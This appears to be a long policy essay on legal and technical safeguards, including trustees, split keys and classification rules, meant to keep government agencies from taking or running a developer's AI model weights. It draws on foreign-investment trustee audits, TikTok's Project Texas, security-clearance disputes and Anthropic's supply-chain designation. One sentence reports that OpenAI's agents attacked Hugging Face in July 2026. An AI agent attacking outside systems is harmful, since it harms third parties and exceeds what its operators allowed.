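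This short list protects the owner's money without letting the owner direct the work. An AI firewall could similarly let an agency keep the right to hear about intrusions and to have its secrets protected, but give it no say over the model.

Supporting rules extend the separation beyond voting rights. The trustees sit on a permanent security committee, whose chair must approve the appointment of the company's security officer. The company must map its networks in detail, showing which ones the owner can reach, and often must run separate email servers. According to the Defense Security Service's *Electronic Communications*, government inspectors judge whether the company monitors messages to the owner well enough. Officials meet the committee at least once a year, and its chair reports every violation, including accidental ones.

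### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) is probably still the most detailed public account of how such trustees behave. It examined 14 contractors with foreign owners and found trustees who seemed actively involved at only two. Trustees earned between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. At one company the three proxy holders met twice a year, and the board hadn't met in person for four years. When officials suggested closer monitoring at two companies, some trustees refused, saying that people who had held important positions shouldn't have to do such detailed work.

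Some trustees also had reasons to please the company. One proxy holder was also the company's part-time chief executive and was paid about $272,000 a year for roughly eight days' work a month, compared with a proxy holder's stipend of $50,000. He and his colleagues refused to let government investigators interview employees without company supervision. In another case, a foreign parent rejected its subsidiary's strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration with the parent. Another parent had lent its subsidiary more than the subsidiary was worth.

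The arrangement could work when trustees took an interest. At one company, the president rejected a new precaution that the security officer wanted. The officer complained to the outside directors, who imposed the precaution and let management think the directors had come up with it. A 1993 government survey had concluded that trustees did best when they could check compliance themselves and worse when they relied on the company's managers.

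GAO did not determine whether any foreign owner had obtained secrets. The Defense Department agreed with most of the report but disputed its claim that most trustees did little.

Later audits looked more at the agency that supervises the trustees, now called the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005), the agency did not know how many contractors operated under these measures or how well they complied overall, and it relied on companies to report their own foreign deals. One foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any measure took effect. The Defense Department rejected GAO's recommendations, but GAO said the department offered no evidence that the existing process was adequate.

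DCSA is busier now. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 it had 479 industrial security staff for more than 12,500 sites, and that they completed over 4,600 reviews and recorded 815 violations. These figures cover every contractor with a clearance, so they don't show whether the foreign-owned ones behave better or worse than the rest. In August 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to examine how companies choose and pay trustees, and whether some people sit on too many boards at once. GAO had raised the questions about selection and pay 29 years earlier. Her letter, on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), contains no findings.

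The workload may soon grow. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending the measures to most noncommercial contracts worth $5 million or more, even if the work involves no secrets, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOD Extends Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence Disclosure Requirements to Unclassified Contracts* (2026). Contractors would have to tell DCSA who ultimately owns them (Covington, 2026). An AI developer with large foreign investors could come under DCSA's supervision through a defense contract, whether or not it wanted help with security.

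### Project Texas

American officials feared that China's government could use TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or manipulate what they saw on the app. The case went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. In August 2022, after long negotiations, TikTok submitted a draft agreement based on a plan it called Project Texas.

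TikTok would put the sensitive parts of its American business into a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security. The subsidiary's directors would need the government's approval and could have no earlier ties to ByteDance. Oracle, an American cloud company, would store American users' data, inspect the app's source code and build the app from the inspected code. If TikTok broke certain terms, the government could order it to suspend the service in the United States.

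The draft would have given agencies a good deal of control over the company. Forbes, which obtained a version of it, reported in 2023 that agencies could have inspected TikTok's servers at short notice, vetoed the hiring of the subsidiary's leading executives, and blocked changes to the rules on what users could post. An AI developer that signed similar terms would give agencies powers close to those a firewall is supposed to deny them, because they could decide who guards its models and when to switch the models off.

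TikTok began carrying out the plan without waiting for a signature, and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it. Some data still got past the barrier. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that managers sometimes told staff to share data, including users' email addresses and birth dates, with ByteDance employees outside the official channels. ByteDance had already admitted in December 2022 that its employees had obtained data on journalists while trying to find the source of leaks to the press.

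### Why the government rejected it

The government never signed the draft, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. When TikTok sued, the government explained its objections in court.

One problem was the amount of code. The government put it at about 2 billion lines and said Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. Reviewers would have to get through about 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance kept changing the code. Officials also thought they lacked the resources and visibility to catch violations, since some data would still flow to ByteDance under the agreement. Above all, they did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith, and the agreement depended on good faith wherever nobody could check.

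TikTok answered that the government had stopped negotiating seriously after receiving the draft and had never properly explained what was wrong with it. TikTok said it had already put much of the plan into practice and had offered a shutdown power that would give violations severe consequences.

The courts sided with the government without deciding whether Project Texas would have worked. In December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law and deferred to the executive branch's judgment that the agreement was not enough. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, relying on the danger to Americans' data. The justices held that the law's validity did not depend on whether they thought the government had chosen the best solution.

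The objection about scale is weaker for an AI firewall. Trustees guarding a model would rule on a small number of unusual requests, such as copying the weights to a government site. A small team could examine each one, without having to understand a huge app that changes every day. But the problem of trust is worse, because no trustee can shut down the NSA if it cheats, while ByteDance stood to lose its American market.

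The government also seems to have become less willing to rely on supervision in general. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) says CFIUS cleared about 15% of the deals it reviewed in 2023 with protective conditions and about 8% in 2024, but cautions that the figures don't establish why the share fell. CFIUS also audits few of the agreements it monitors. According to Reed Smith, it had 234 agreements to monitor in 2025 and carried out 40 on-site audits, so at most about one agreement in six was audited. Wiley Rein reports that CFIUS made 79 site visits and imposed five penalties in 2024, though the counts of site visits and audits may not measure the same thing.

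### What remains of the design

President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law while his administration arranged a sale. The deal closed in January 2026, and ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new joint venture, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX hold 15% each. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to get another 30.1%, according to a company memo that Fortune (2025) described.

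Much of Project Texas survived the change of owners. The venture grew out of the TikTok U.S. Data Security subsidiary, according to its announcement on Silver Lake's website, and it makes its own decisions about content moderation. Oracle still holds the data. It also keeps the recommendation algorithm in its American cloud and helps the venture check the source code as a "trusted security partner," according to Chain Store Age. The venture must retrain the algorithm on American users' data. TikTok's global business still runs advertising and e-commerce in the United States, and its chief executive has one of the venture's seven board seats.

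Two changes matter for anyone copying the design. Oracle, once an outside inspector under contract, now owns part of the company it inspects and has an executive on its board, so it would lose money if it found a problem serious enough to stop the service. Fortune (2025) reported in September that the federal government said it would take neither a stake nor a board seat, a less intrusive role than the 2022 draft would have given it. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of how the venture works.

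In another recent case, the U.S. government took more power for itself. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government obtained a "golden share," which lets it veto certain company decisions. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls this a significant new tool for foreign-investment reviews. Giving the government a golden share in an AI developer in return for security help would defeat the firewall.

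### Appointing and paying trustees who can refuse

Three private trustees, rather than a public commission, could hold the second lock on a model. The same three acts would need their approval: copying the weights elsewhere, opening the sealed hardware, and adding an agency's software to the approved list. Whether they ever refused would depend largely on how the developer appointed and paid them.

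In a proxy agreement, the foreign owner picks the trustees and the government approves them. Copying this would let an agency help choose the people who are meant to resist its pressure. The developer shouldn't choose all three trustees either, because it may want a contract that depends on giving in to the agency. It could pick one trustee and let a professional body named in the agreement pick another, and those two would choose the third. (A university that depends on federal research grants would be a poor substitute for the professional body.) An agency could object to a candidate on stated grounds, such as debts to a foreign government, and an independent arbitrator would rule on the objection. The government could still block a candidate without openly objecting, by refusing a security clearance.

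Trustees also need protection from dismissal. At one contractor that GAO examined, the foreign owner replaced two company presidents in a row, and the first claimed he had lost his job for trying to enforce the security agreement. The owner said the reason was poor results, and the outside directors accepted that explanation. Each trustee should serve a single fixed term that neither the developer nor an agency can end early unless the arbitrator finds misconduct. A private contract can include this protection without the constitutional problems that arise when public officials are protected from removal.

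The developer would have to pay the trustees, since federal money would give agencies leverage over them. It could put several years' fees and expenses into a separate fund at the start, so that it couldn't punish the trustees for a refusal by cutting their budget. The trustees would take no other work from the developer, its investors or any agency during their terms or for some years afterward. The fund should also pay for a few engineers who work only for the trustees. The passive trustees GAO described mostly left the checking to a security officer employed by the company, and an AI developer's trustees would probably do the same if they had no technical staff.

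### What the trustees could refuse

The trustees' authority should be narrow. They could refuse requests from an agency, the developer, or both together, but only for the three acts covered by the lock. Like the commissioners, they couldn't run the model or stop the developer from disconnecting its machines. They would record each refusal or approval with written reasons. If they approved every request for years, outsiders would have grounds to ask whether the trustees were reading the requests.

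A trustee can turn down a government request but must obey a valid court order. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over the keys that protected all its customers' traffic. Its owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied them on 11 pages of tiny print. After the court began to fine him $5,000 a day, he handed over usable keys and closed the service. Apple had more success in 2016, when it fought an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The government dropped the case after it found another way into the phone.

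Levison already had what the court wanted, while Apple would have had to create it and could afford a long legal fight. An AI developer can avoid Levison's position by arranging the lock so that each trustee's share works only inside sealed hardware, to approve one recorded act at a time, which leaves no master key for anyone to hand over. The agreement can also require the trustees to challenge any order that goes beyond security work, and the fund can pay their lawyers. A court could still order all three trustees to approve an act, but a judge would have examined the request first, which doesn't happen when a worried executive agrees to one over the phone.

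Congress or the president could also bypass the trustees. Leicht suggests that a president could quickly turn an AI company into "a locked-down quasi-governmental body" using export control rules and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Private trustees offer little protection against that. They are more useful against an agency that wants access but doesn't want to ask for a formal order.

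### When the custodian depends on federal contracts

Oracle would be a natural candidate to guard an AI model, since it runs large data centers and has done similar work for TikTok. But it also sells cloud services to the Pentagon, under a contract it shares with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company in this position would find it hard to refuse the government.

Suppose a custodian earns $20 million a year for guarding a model and $2 billion a year from federal contracts. If refusing an agency created even a 1% chance of losing a year's federal business, the expected loss would be 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million, as much as the custodian's annual fee for guarding the model. No official would need to threaten the custodian, because its managers would already know about the June memorandum's rule on ending contracts.

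Paying the custodian more would help only up to a point, because a very large fee would make it dependent on the developer. It is better to divide the work. A cloud company can supply the building and the machines, which few others could do at this scale. The trustees can hold their shares of the key and do no business with the federal government. Encryption and attestation would then limit, though not eliminate, what the cloud company could do without the trustees.

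Security firms pose a similar problem, because many of the best sell to intelligence agencies or recruit from them. A rule that a custodian may earn no more than, say, 5% of its income from the federal government would exclude much of the industry. The trustees could still hire one of these firms to test their security, as long as the firm never held a share of the key. If no competent firm met the limit at first, the developer could pay to set up a nonprofit custodian. This would take time, but the nonprofit would have no business with other customers to protect.

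### Evaluators and auditors as a counterweight

Several proposals would bring other private bodies into AI developers, mainly to judge whether models are safe. They include the evaluators in the FRONTIER Act and a self-regulatory organization for the industry, which Leicht says the White House has been pursuing. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong.

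An evaluator has to query the model and can publish a warning, but it can't stop an agency from copying the weights. An auditor compares records with the rules and finds violations after they happen. A trustee can block a violation beforehand without using the model, but knows much less about the model than an evaluator does. One organization shouldn't do all three jobs. An evaluator that also held a share of the key would have a reason to want access to the model and a say in granting it, and an auditor that was also a trustee couldn't credibly review its own approvals.

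Evaluators have the same financial weakness as the trustees. Most would depend on developers for access and fees, and the larger ones would probably want government work too. GAO reports that agencies already rely on independent auditors and monitors to check compliance with foreign-investment agreements. Those auditors and monitors are in a comparable position, but they at least share the government's aim of restraining the company. An auditor of an AI firewall would sometimes have to report that an agency had broken the rules, and would need the same fixed terms and prepaid budget as the trustees.

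The best argument for evaluators is competence. Leicht thinks a market of private evaluators could outgrow the state's own capacity, which would make it harder for intelligence agencies to claim that only they can do the work. Similarly, with custody, if a developer's trustees could call on private experts who investigate intrusions well, the agency would have fewer reasons to ask for deep access. Leicht admits that none of this is "government-proof under the most adversarial circumstances," but expects that many officials would rather not do the job themselves. That seems plausible for civilian officials worried about dangerous models, but less so for an intelligence agency that has said it wants access to all of them.

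## Limiting the leverage that secrecy and security clearances give

An agency can gain influence over a developer without having access to the model weights. Once a company depends on classified help, officials decide which of its employees may receive classified information, and those employees can't share it with uncleared colleagues, investors or the press. An official who wanted the company to delay a release or relax a safeguard could hint that its head of security might lose her clearance. Encryption and split keys don't prevent this pressure, so a firewall has to limit it separately.

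### When the government can classify private research

Most classification in the United States rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An authorized official may classify information only if all of these are true:

- The government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had someone produce it.
- It belongs to one of eight subject categories, one of which is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security.
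- The official expects its unauthorized release to damage national security and can describe the damage.

Research on frontier models would easily fit the subject categories, so developers depend on the test of ownership or control for protection. If a company trains a model with its own money on its own machines, officials can't classify the weights under this order just because they are dangerous.

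Accepting help could weaken that protection. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. If a developer moved its weights to a government site and let an agency decide who could work on them, the agency might claim control and classify them. The developer's engineers would then need clearances to work on their own model. The developer could reply that no agency originated the weights. That seems the better reading, but no court appears to have decided the question.

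A more likely problem is that classified information gets mixed into the company's work. If the NSA describes a classified attack method and an engineer writes a repair plan that explains it, the plan is classified too. The same could happen to the results of a classified test. A developer that accepted a lot of classified help might gradually lose the freedom to publish its security research, or even to discuss it with most of its staff.

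The rule for nuclear data is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret as soon as anyone creates it, whoever owns it, unless the government has declassified it. People call such information "born secret." In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to private research.

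The nuclear rule affects AI developers mainly when a model can explain weapon design, since its answers might count as secret even if nobody gave it classified documents. Congress could write a similar rule for AI research in general. That would badly weaken a firewall, because officials would decide who could work on a company's discoveries from the moment its staff made them.

Secrecy orders on patent applications are a smaller worry. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defense agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The order can cover private work. It lasts a year, but the patent office can renew it repeatedly. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering an encryption device, and the government withdrew it within months after public protests.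 An AI developer can usually avoid such orders by not applying for a patent, since most of its valuable know-how is already a trade secret.

### What a clearance is and what a firm loses without one

A clearance is an official decision that someone may see classified information up to a certain level. Applicants need a sponsor, either an agency or a contractor with classified work. Investigators check the applicant's history, and an official weighs it against 13 guidelines. Officials must resolve doubts in favor of national security, which usually means against the applicant. A cleared person also needs a work-related reason to see each secret, so an agency can stop briefing someone without revoking their clearance.

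Companies need clearances too. Under the industrial security rules, a contractor's senior manager and its security officer must both hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's. If either loses theirs, the company's clearance can be at risk unless it appoints a replacement. Executives of technology companies with classified federal work often hold clearances, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say*. Its sources said officials had discussed revoking the clearance of Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, but that he still held it in November 2026.

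In 1953 the Navy told an engineering company to keep its general manager, William Greene, away from classified work. The company depended on military contracts, so he lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959 because neither Congress nor the president had authorized a process that kept him from confronting his accusers. President Eisenhower then gave most contractor employees the right to a hearing, though agencies can withhold some of the evidence.

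If the government denied or revoked the clearance of an AI developer's security chief, she couldn't attend a briefing about an attack on her own network or read the full results of a secret test. If the machines were at a classified site, she might not be able to enter the building. Her company would have to replace her or manage without some of the government's help.

### Why courts rarely review a denial

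The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking problem, and then dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal was justified. The majority reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about future behavior, which outsiders are poorly placed to evaluate. It added that courts hesitate to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise."

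Later courts applied this reasoning to many lawsuits over clearances, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether the reasoning covers claims that an official violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided a few months after *Egan*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out, though his case was about losing a job rather than a clearance. Judges are now deciding which case's approach applies when a president revokes clearances to punish people.

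### Clearances as punishment

Chris Krebs led CISA until President Trump fired him in November 2020 for rejecting claims that the election was rigged. On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance. He also told them to suspend the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security firm SentinelOne, pending a review. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later. The government doesn't appear to have announced the outcome of its review of the firm's clearances.

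SentinelOne could keep operating because it needed few clearances. The same order would do much more harm to an AI developer that relied on cleared staff to run its defenses.

Trump used a similar method against law firms that had sued or investigated him or worked for his opponents. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* describes orders that threatened the firms' clearances and government contracts. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free legal work within a week of the order against it, and Trump withdrew the order. Four other firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, sued and won in the district courts.

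The Justice Department was ready to drop its appeals in March 2026 but changed its mind, and the appeals court in Washington heard them on May 14. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represents a Republican. The department's lawyer agreed that no court could review such a decision. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws. According to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026), he took the same position on revoking a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe.

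The same judges heard the case of Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer who had represented the whistleblower in Trump's first impeachment. Trump revoked his clearance in March 2025. Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid that December, and the government told the court it would obey the order to restore his clearance while it appealed, according to Law360's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*. Zaid's lawyer argued that *Egan* didn't apply because no agency had made an individual judgment for the courts to defer to. The president had decided first, without notice, an interview or a chance to appeal, and the agencies had carried it out, as Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports.

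The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled in either matter. On November 19 the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, was still discussing what the administration might do after a divided decision (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

Trump announced his decisions and reasons publicly, which gave these challengers an advantage that an AI developer might lack. A judge has less to examine when the government revokes a clearance more quietly. When the Pentagon revoked former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's eligibility for a security clearance in August 2026, it accused him of disclosing secrets about the president's plane. Kendall said nobody had told him what he had supposedly revealed, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*. Outsiders can't tell whether the accusation is true.

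Revoking a clearance can also end someone's work immediately. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials and ended any government jobs or contracts they held, according to TRT World's *Gabbard revokes 37 security clearances over Obama-era Russia intel report*. One of them was Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer.

None of these cases involved an agency demanding a model in exchange for a clearance. They are evidence that officials will use clearances against people for other purposes, and that some targets give in before a court can help them.

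### Anthropic's supply-chain designation

Officials can also put pressure on a developer through its customers. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for every lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

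Hegseth issued the formal decision on March 3. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. The department relied on two laws against "supply chain risk," and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

Anthropic won in California on August 27. Judge Rita Lin found that one of the laws, a defense procurement statute, covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

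On September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the department could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude would fail when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept a defense secretary's demands or risk being labeled a threat.

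The department had a real concern, since a military commander has to know whether a system will work. It could have met much of that concern by not buying Claude. The designation went further and restricted contractors, but it did not give the department access to Claude or make Anthropic change the model. Seventeen former national security officials argued that the government had made its decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

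Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favored the executive branch. The designation remains in force until a court or the department changes it.

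The ruling doesn't outlaw a firewall that keeps an agency from using its security role to run a model, because that firewall is separate from any product the agency has bought. But a developer that refused an agency's request might reasonably worry about how the Pentagon would react as a customer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department issued a directive against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after the president promised a voluntary system in Executive Order 14409. In practice, both models went off the market. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so such a directive can affect a company's own staff as well as customers abroad.

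The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, and the models were available again by early August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). No court appears to have ruled on the suspension. The main export control law exempts most such decisions from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court, which makes this power unusually quick to use and hard to contest.

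The Center for American Progress, a research group critical of the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the controls may have been legitimate. It objects to the lack of public rules and thinks other developers noticed what had happened. Two weeks after the suspension, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request. We can only guess whether OpenAI feared the same treatment, but the request would have been harder to refuse in June than in May.

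### How secrecy weakens the firewall's own checks

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the NSA's benchmark for early review is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The secrecy could also hide the kind of wider review that Davis Wright Tremaine warned about.

The unpublished access framework of August 2026 creates a similar problem. Suppose an agency asks a developer for a copy of an unreleased model and says the framework allows it. A participating company could check the text, but a trustee or auditor might not be allowed to see it, and would then have to approve or judge the request without knowing the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote online that the country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules." *As AI models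 break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers also criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc."

Secret rules could also hide favoritism. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that quietly names one political party a "trusted partner" and lets it use a new model before an election, while the other party waits. Nobody has reported this happening, but the public couldn't rule it out from the available documents.

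Classification can keep the people best placed to report misuse from doing so. Staff who receive clearances sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose secrets, so an engineer who saw an agency run a model might be unable to tell her chief executive. If the company sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

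The Supreme Court approved the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the plane carried secret equipment, and the justices accepted the claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and gave little detail about the equipment. A later court declined to find that the government committed fraud, but the secrecy had kept embarrassing evidence from the families' lawyers.

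### The case for secrecy

Publishing the full cyber benchmark could defeat its purpose. A developer could train its model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. American hackers use some of the test methods abroad, and describing those methods would help their targets defend themselves.

Secrecy also makes some help possible. If a warning comes from an informant inside a foreign service, the agency can share it only with people it trusts not to repeat it. The agency must also be able to immediately cut off access for anyone it suspects of spying, because a long hearing could give a spy time to take more secrets. Companies may also speak more frankly about their weaknesses if rivals can't read the discussion.

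These arguments justify keeping sources, attack methods and unfixed flaws secret. They are much weaker reasons for keeping secret the rules about who may run a model, for how long and for what purpose, since knowing those rules wouldn't help a thief much. According to Forlini, it was unclear whether the White House withheld the framework to protect national security or to avoid outside criticism.

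The US government has published redacted rules on how agencies may use communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, while keeping the targets secret. It could also publish redacted rules on how agencies may use AI models, while keeping the targets of that use secret.

### Narrow classification guides and public access rules

A classification guide shows staff which facts are secret, at what level and for how long. Agencies already write these guides for other programs. A guide for AI security help, attached to the agreement with the developer, could divide information as follows.

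| Information | Treatment |
|---|---|
| How an agency learned of a planned attack | Classified |
| Attack methods that an agency uses in a test | Classified |
| Exact questions in the cyber benchmark | Classified |
| What the benchmark measures, and roughly where the threshold is | Public |
| A flaw in the developer's defenses | The developer's secret, with only the agency's attack method classified |
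| The developer's weights, code and research | Never classified because of security help |
| Who may use a model, for what purpose and for how long | Public |
| The number and length of government access periods | Public after a short delay |

The agreement should also state that helping to guard a model doesn't give an agency ownership or control of it. The agency then couldn't cite ownership or control as grounds for classifying weights held on a government site. Agencies should put their secrets in a separate document where possible, so that the developer's repair plan can stay unclassified.

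Congress would have to ban classification of the access rules by statute, because a president can change an executive order. Executive Order 13526 already forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the executive branch mostly enforces that ban against itself. A better law would make unpublished access rules invalid, so that an agency couldn't justify running a model by citing terms the public couldn't read.

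### Outside reviewers and appeals

Some disputes will still involve real secrets, so the firewall needs outsiders who can see them. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government's position. A similar group of lawyers and engineers could review disputed access to an AI model and publish as much of the result as possible.

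Reviewers with clearances are vulnerable to the same pressure as the developer. Congress could let an agency other than the one giving the help decide on their clearances, and require a judge's approval to remove a reviewer during a case. Federal judges don't need clearances, so an agency can't exclude them by refusing one. The congressional committees that oversee intelligence should also get the full record.

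An appeals process has to let an agency act quickly against a suspected spy. The agency could suspend someone's access at once, but it would have to give a cleared reviewer its reasons within three days and get a decision within 30 days. In the meantime, the developer could name a temporary replacement, and the agency would have to brief that person. The reviewer would pay special attention to suspensions that came soon after the developer had refused a request.

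Federal law already forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing. Congress could extend the ban to protect people who enforce a firewall, and let courts hear claims of retaliation, since *Egan* left room for Congress to authorize review. Courts are more willing to enforce a right to appeal than to decide who deserves trust. In a case about dismissals rather than clearances, a divided federal appeals court upheld an order letting fired intelligence officers appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The administration would probably argue that reviewing clearances intrudes on the president's constitutional powers, and the pending cases may determine how strong that argument is.

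### Enough cleared staff

A developer should have more cleared people than it needs. Suppose its security team needs three, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing access in a given year. With exactly three, the chance of having too few is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With six, at least four would have to lose access, and the chance falls to about 0.13%.

Extra cleared staff wouldn't help against an order that covers the whole company, like the one against SentinelOne. If there were a 5% chance of such an order, the developer would have at least a 5% chance of having too few cleared staff, no matter how many people it had cleared. It could reduce the damage by paying an outside security firm with its own clearances, and by asking agencies for unclassified versions of urgent warnings. An agency can often tell a company which server to disconnect without explaining how it knows.

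The developer should also avoid requiring government clearances for ordinary work on the weights. If only cleared people could operate the model, officials would have a veto over who ran it. The strictest security levels do require very thorough vetting, and the government's clearance system is an obvious source. But the company could treat government background checks as advice, make the final decision itself, and reserve clearances for the few people who need classified information.

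## Checking compliance through inspectors general and Congress

A developer can record what an agency does on the developer's own machines, but it can't see what happens to passwords, test results or copied files after they reach the agency. Only someone with a right to look inside the agency can check that, which in the United States mostly means inspectors general and the House and Senate intelligence committees. Both have overseen secret systems that officials could use only under strict rules. They have uncovered many violations, but often years after the violations began, and have rarely been able to stop one by themselves.

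### What an inspector general can do

Under the Inspector General Act of 1978 and similar laws for the intelligence agencies, an agency's inspector general can read its records, question its staff and demand documents from outside companies. The inspector general reports to the agency's head and to Congress at least twice a year. If the inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency's head must send that report to Congress within seven days.

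Auditors could use these powers to check a firewall by comparing a developer's log of requests with the agency's account of its work, or by searching the agency's servers for copied weights. But an inspector general can only recommend changes. Auditors who found analysts running a copied model could tell the agency's head, Congress and prosecutors, but they couldn't order anyone to switch it off. The heads of some security agencies can also block an inquiry on national security grounds, although they have to explain the decision to Congress. One of them is the defense secretary, whose department includes the NSA.

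### What the intelligence committees can do

Federal law requires the president to keep both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. For covert actions, which are secret operations to influence events abroad, the president can limit notice in extraordinary circumstances to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

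The committees can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, write legislation and refuse to authorize money. Senators can also reject the president's nominees. Nearly all of this takes a majority, and often the votes of colleagues who don't know the secret. A single member who learns of a misuse can do little except object in private. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but a member who revealed a secret program that way could lose their committee seat.

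An agency that used a developer's model for spying would probably have to tell the committees, but it might decide there was nothing to report if it thought of the same work as security help.

### The surveillance program that began in 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect some of Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. The NSA also collected in bulk records of who had contacted whom.

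The NSA's inspector general didn't learn of the program until August 2002, about ten months after it began. According to a draft history by his office, which Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA's director had to make a case to the White House for telling him. In late 2003 the inspector general and the NSA's top lawyer asked to see the Justice Department's legal opinion on the program, and the vice president's lawyer refused. The inspector general could therefore check whether analysts were following the president's order, but not whether the order was legal.

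The NSA's director briefed the senior members of the intelligence committees on the agency's warrantless surveillance program on October 25, 2001, and officials held 17 briefings before The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. The Congressional Research Service later concluded that telling so few members appeared inconsistent with the law, because the program wasn't a covert action.

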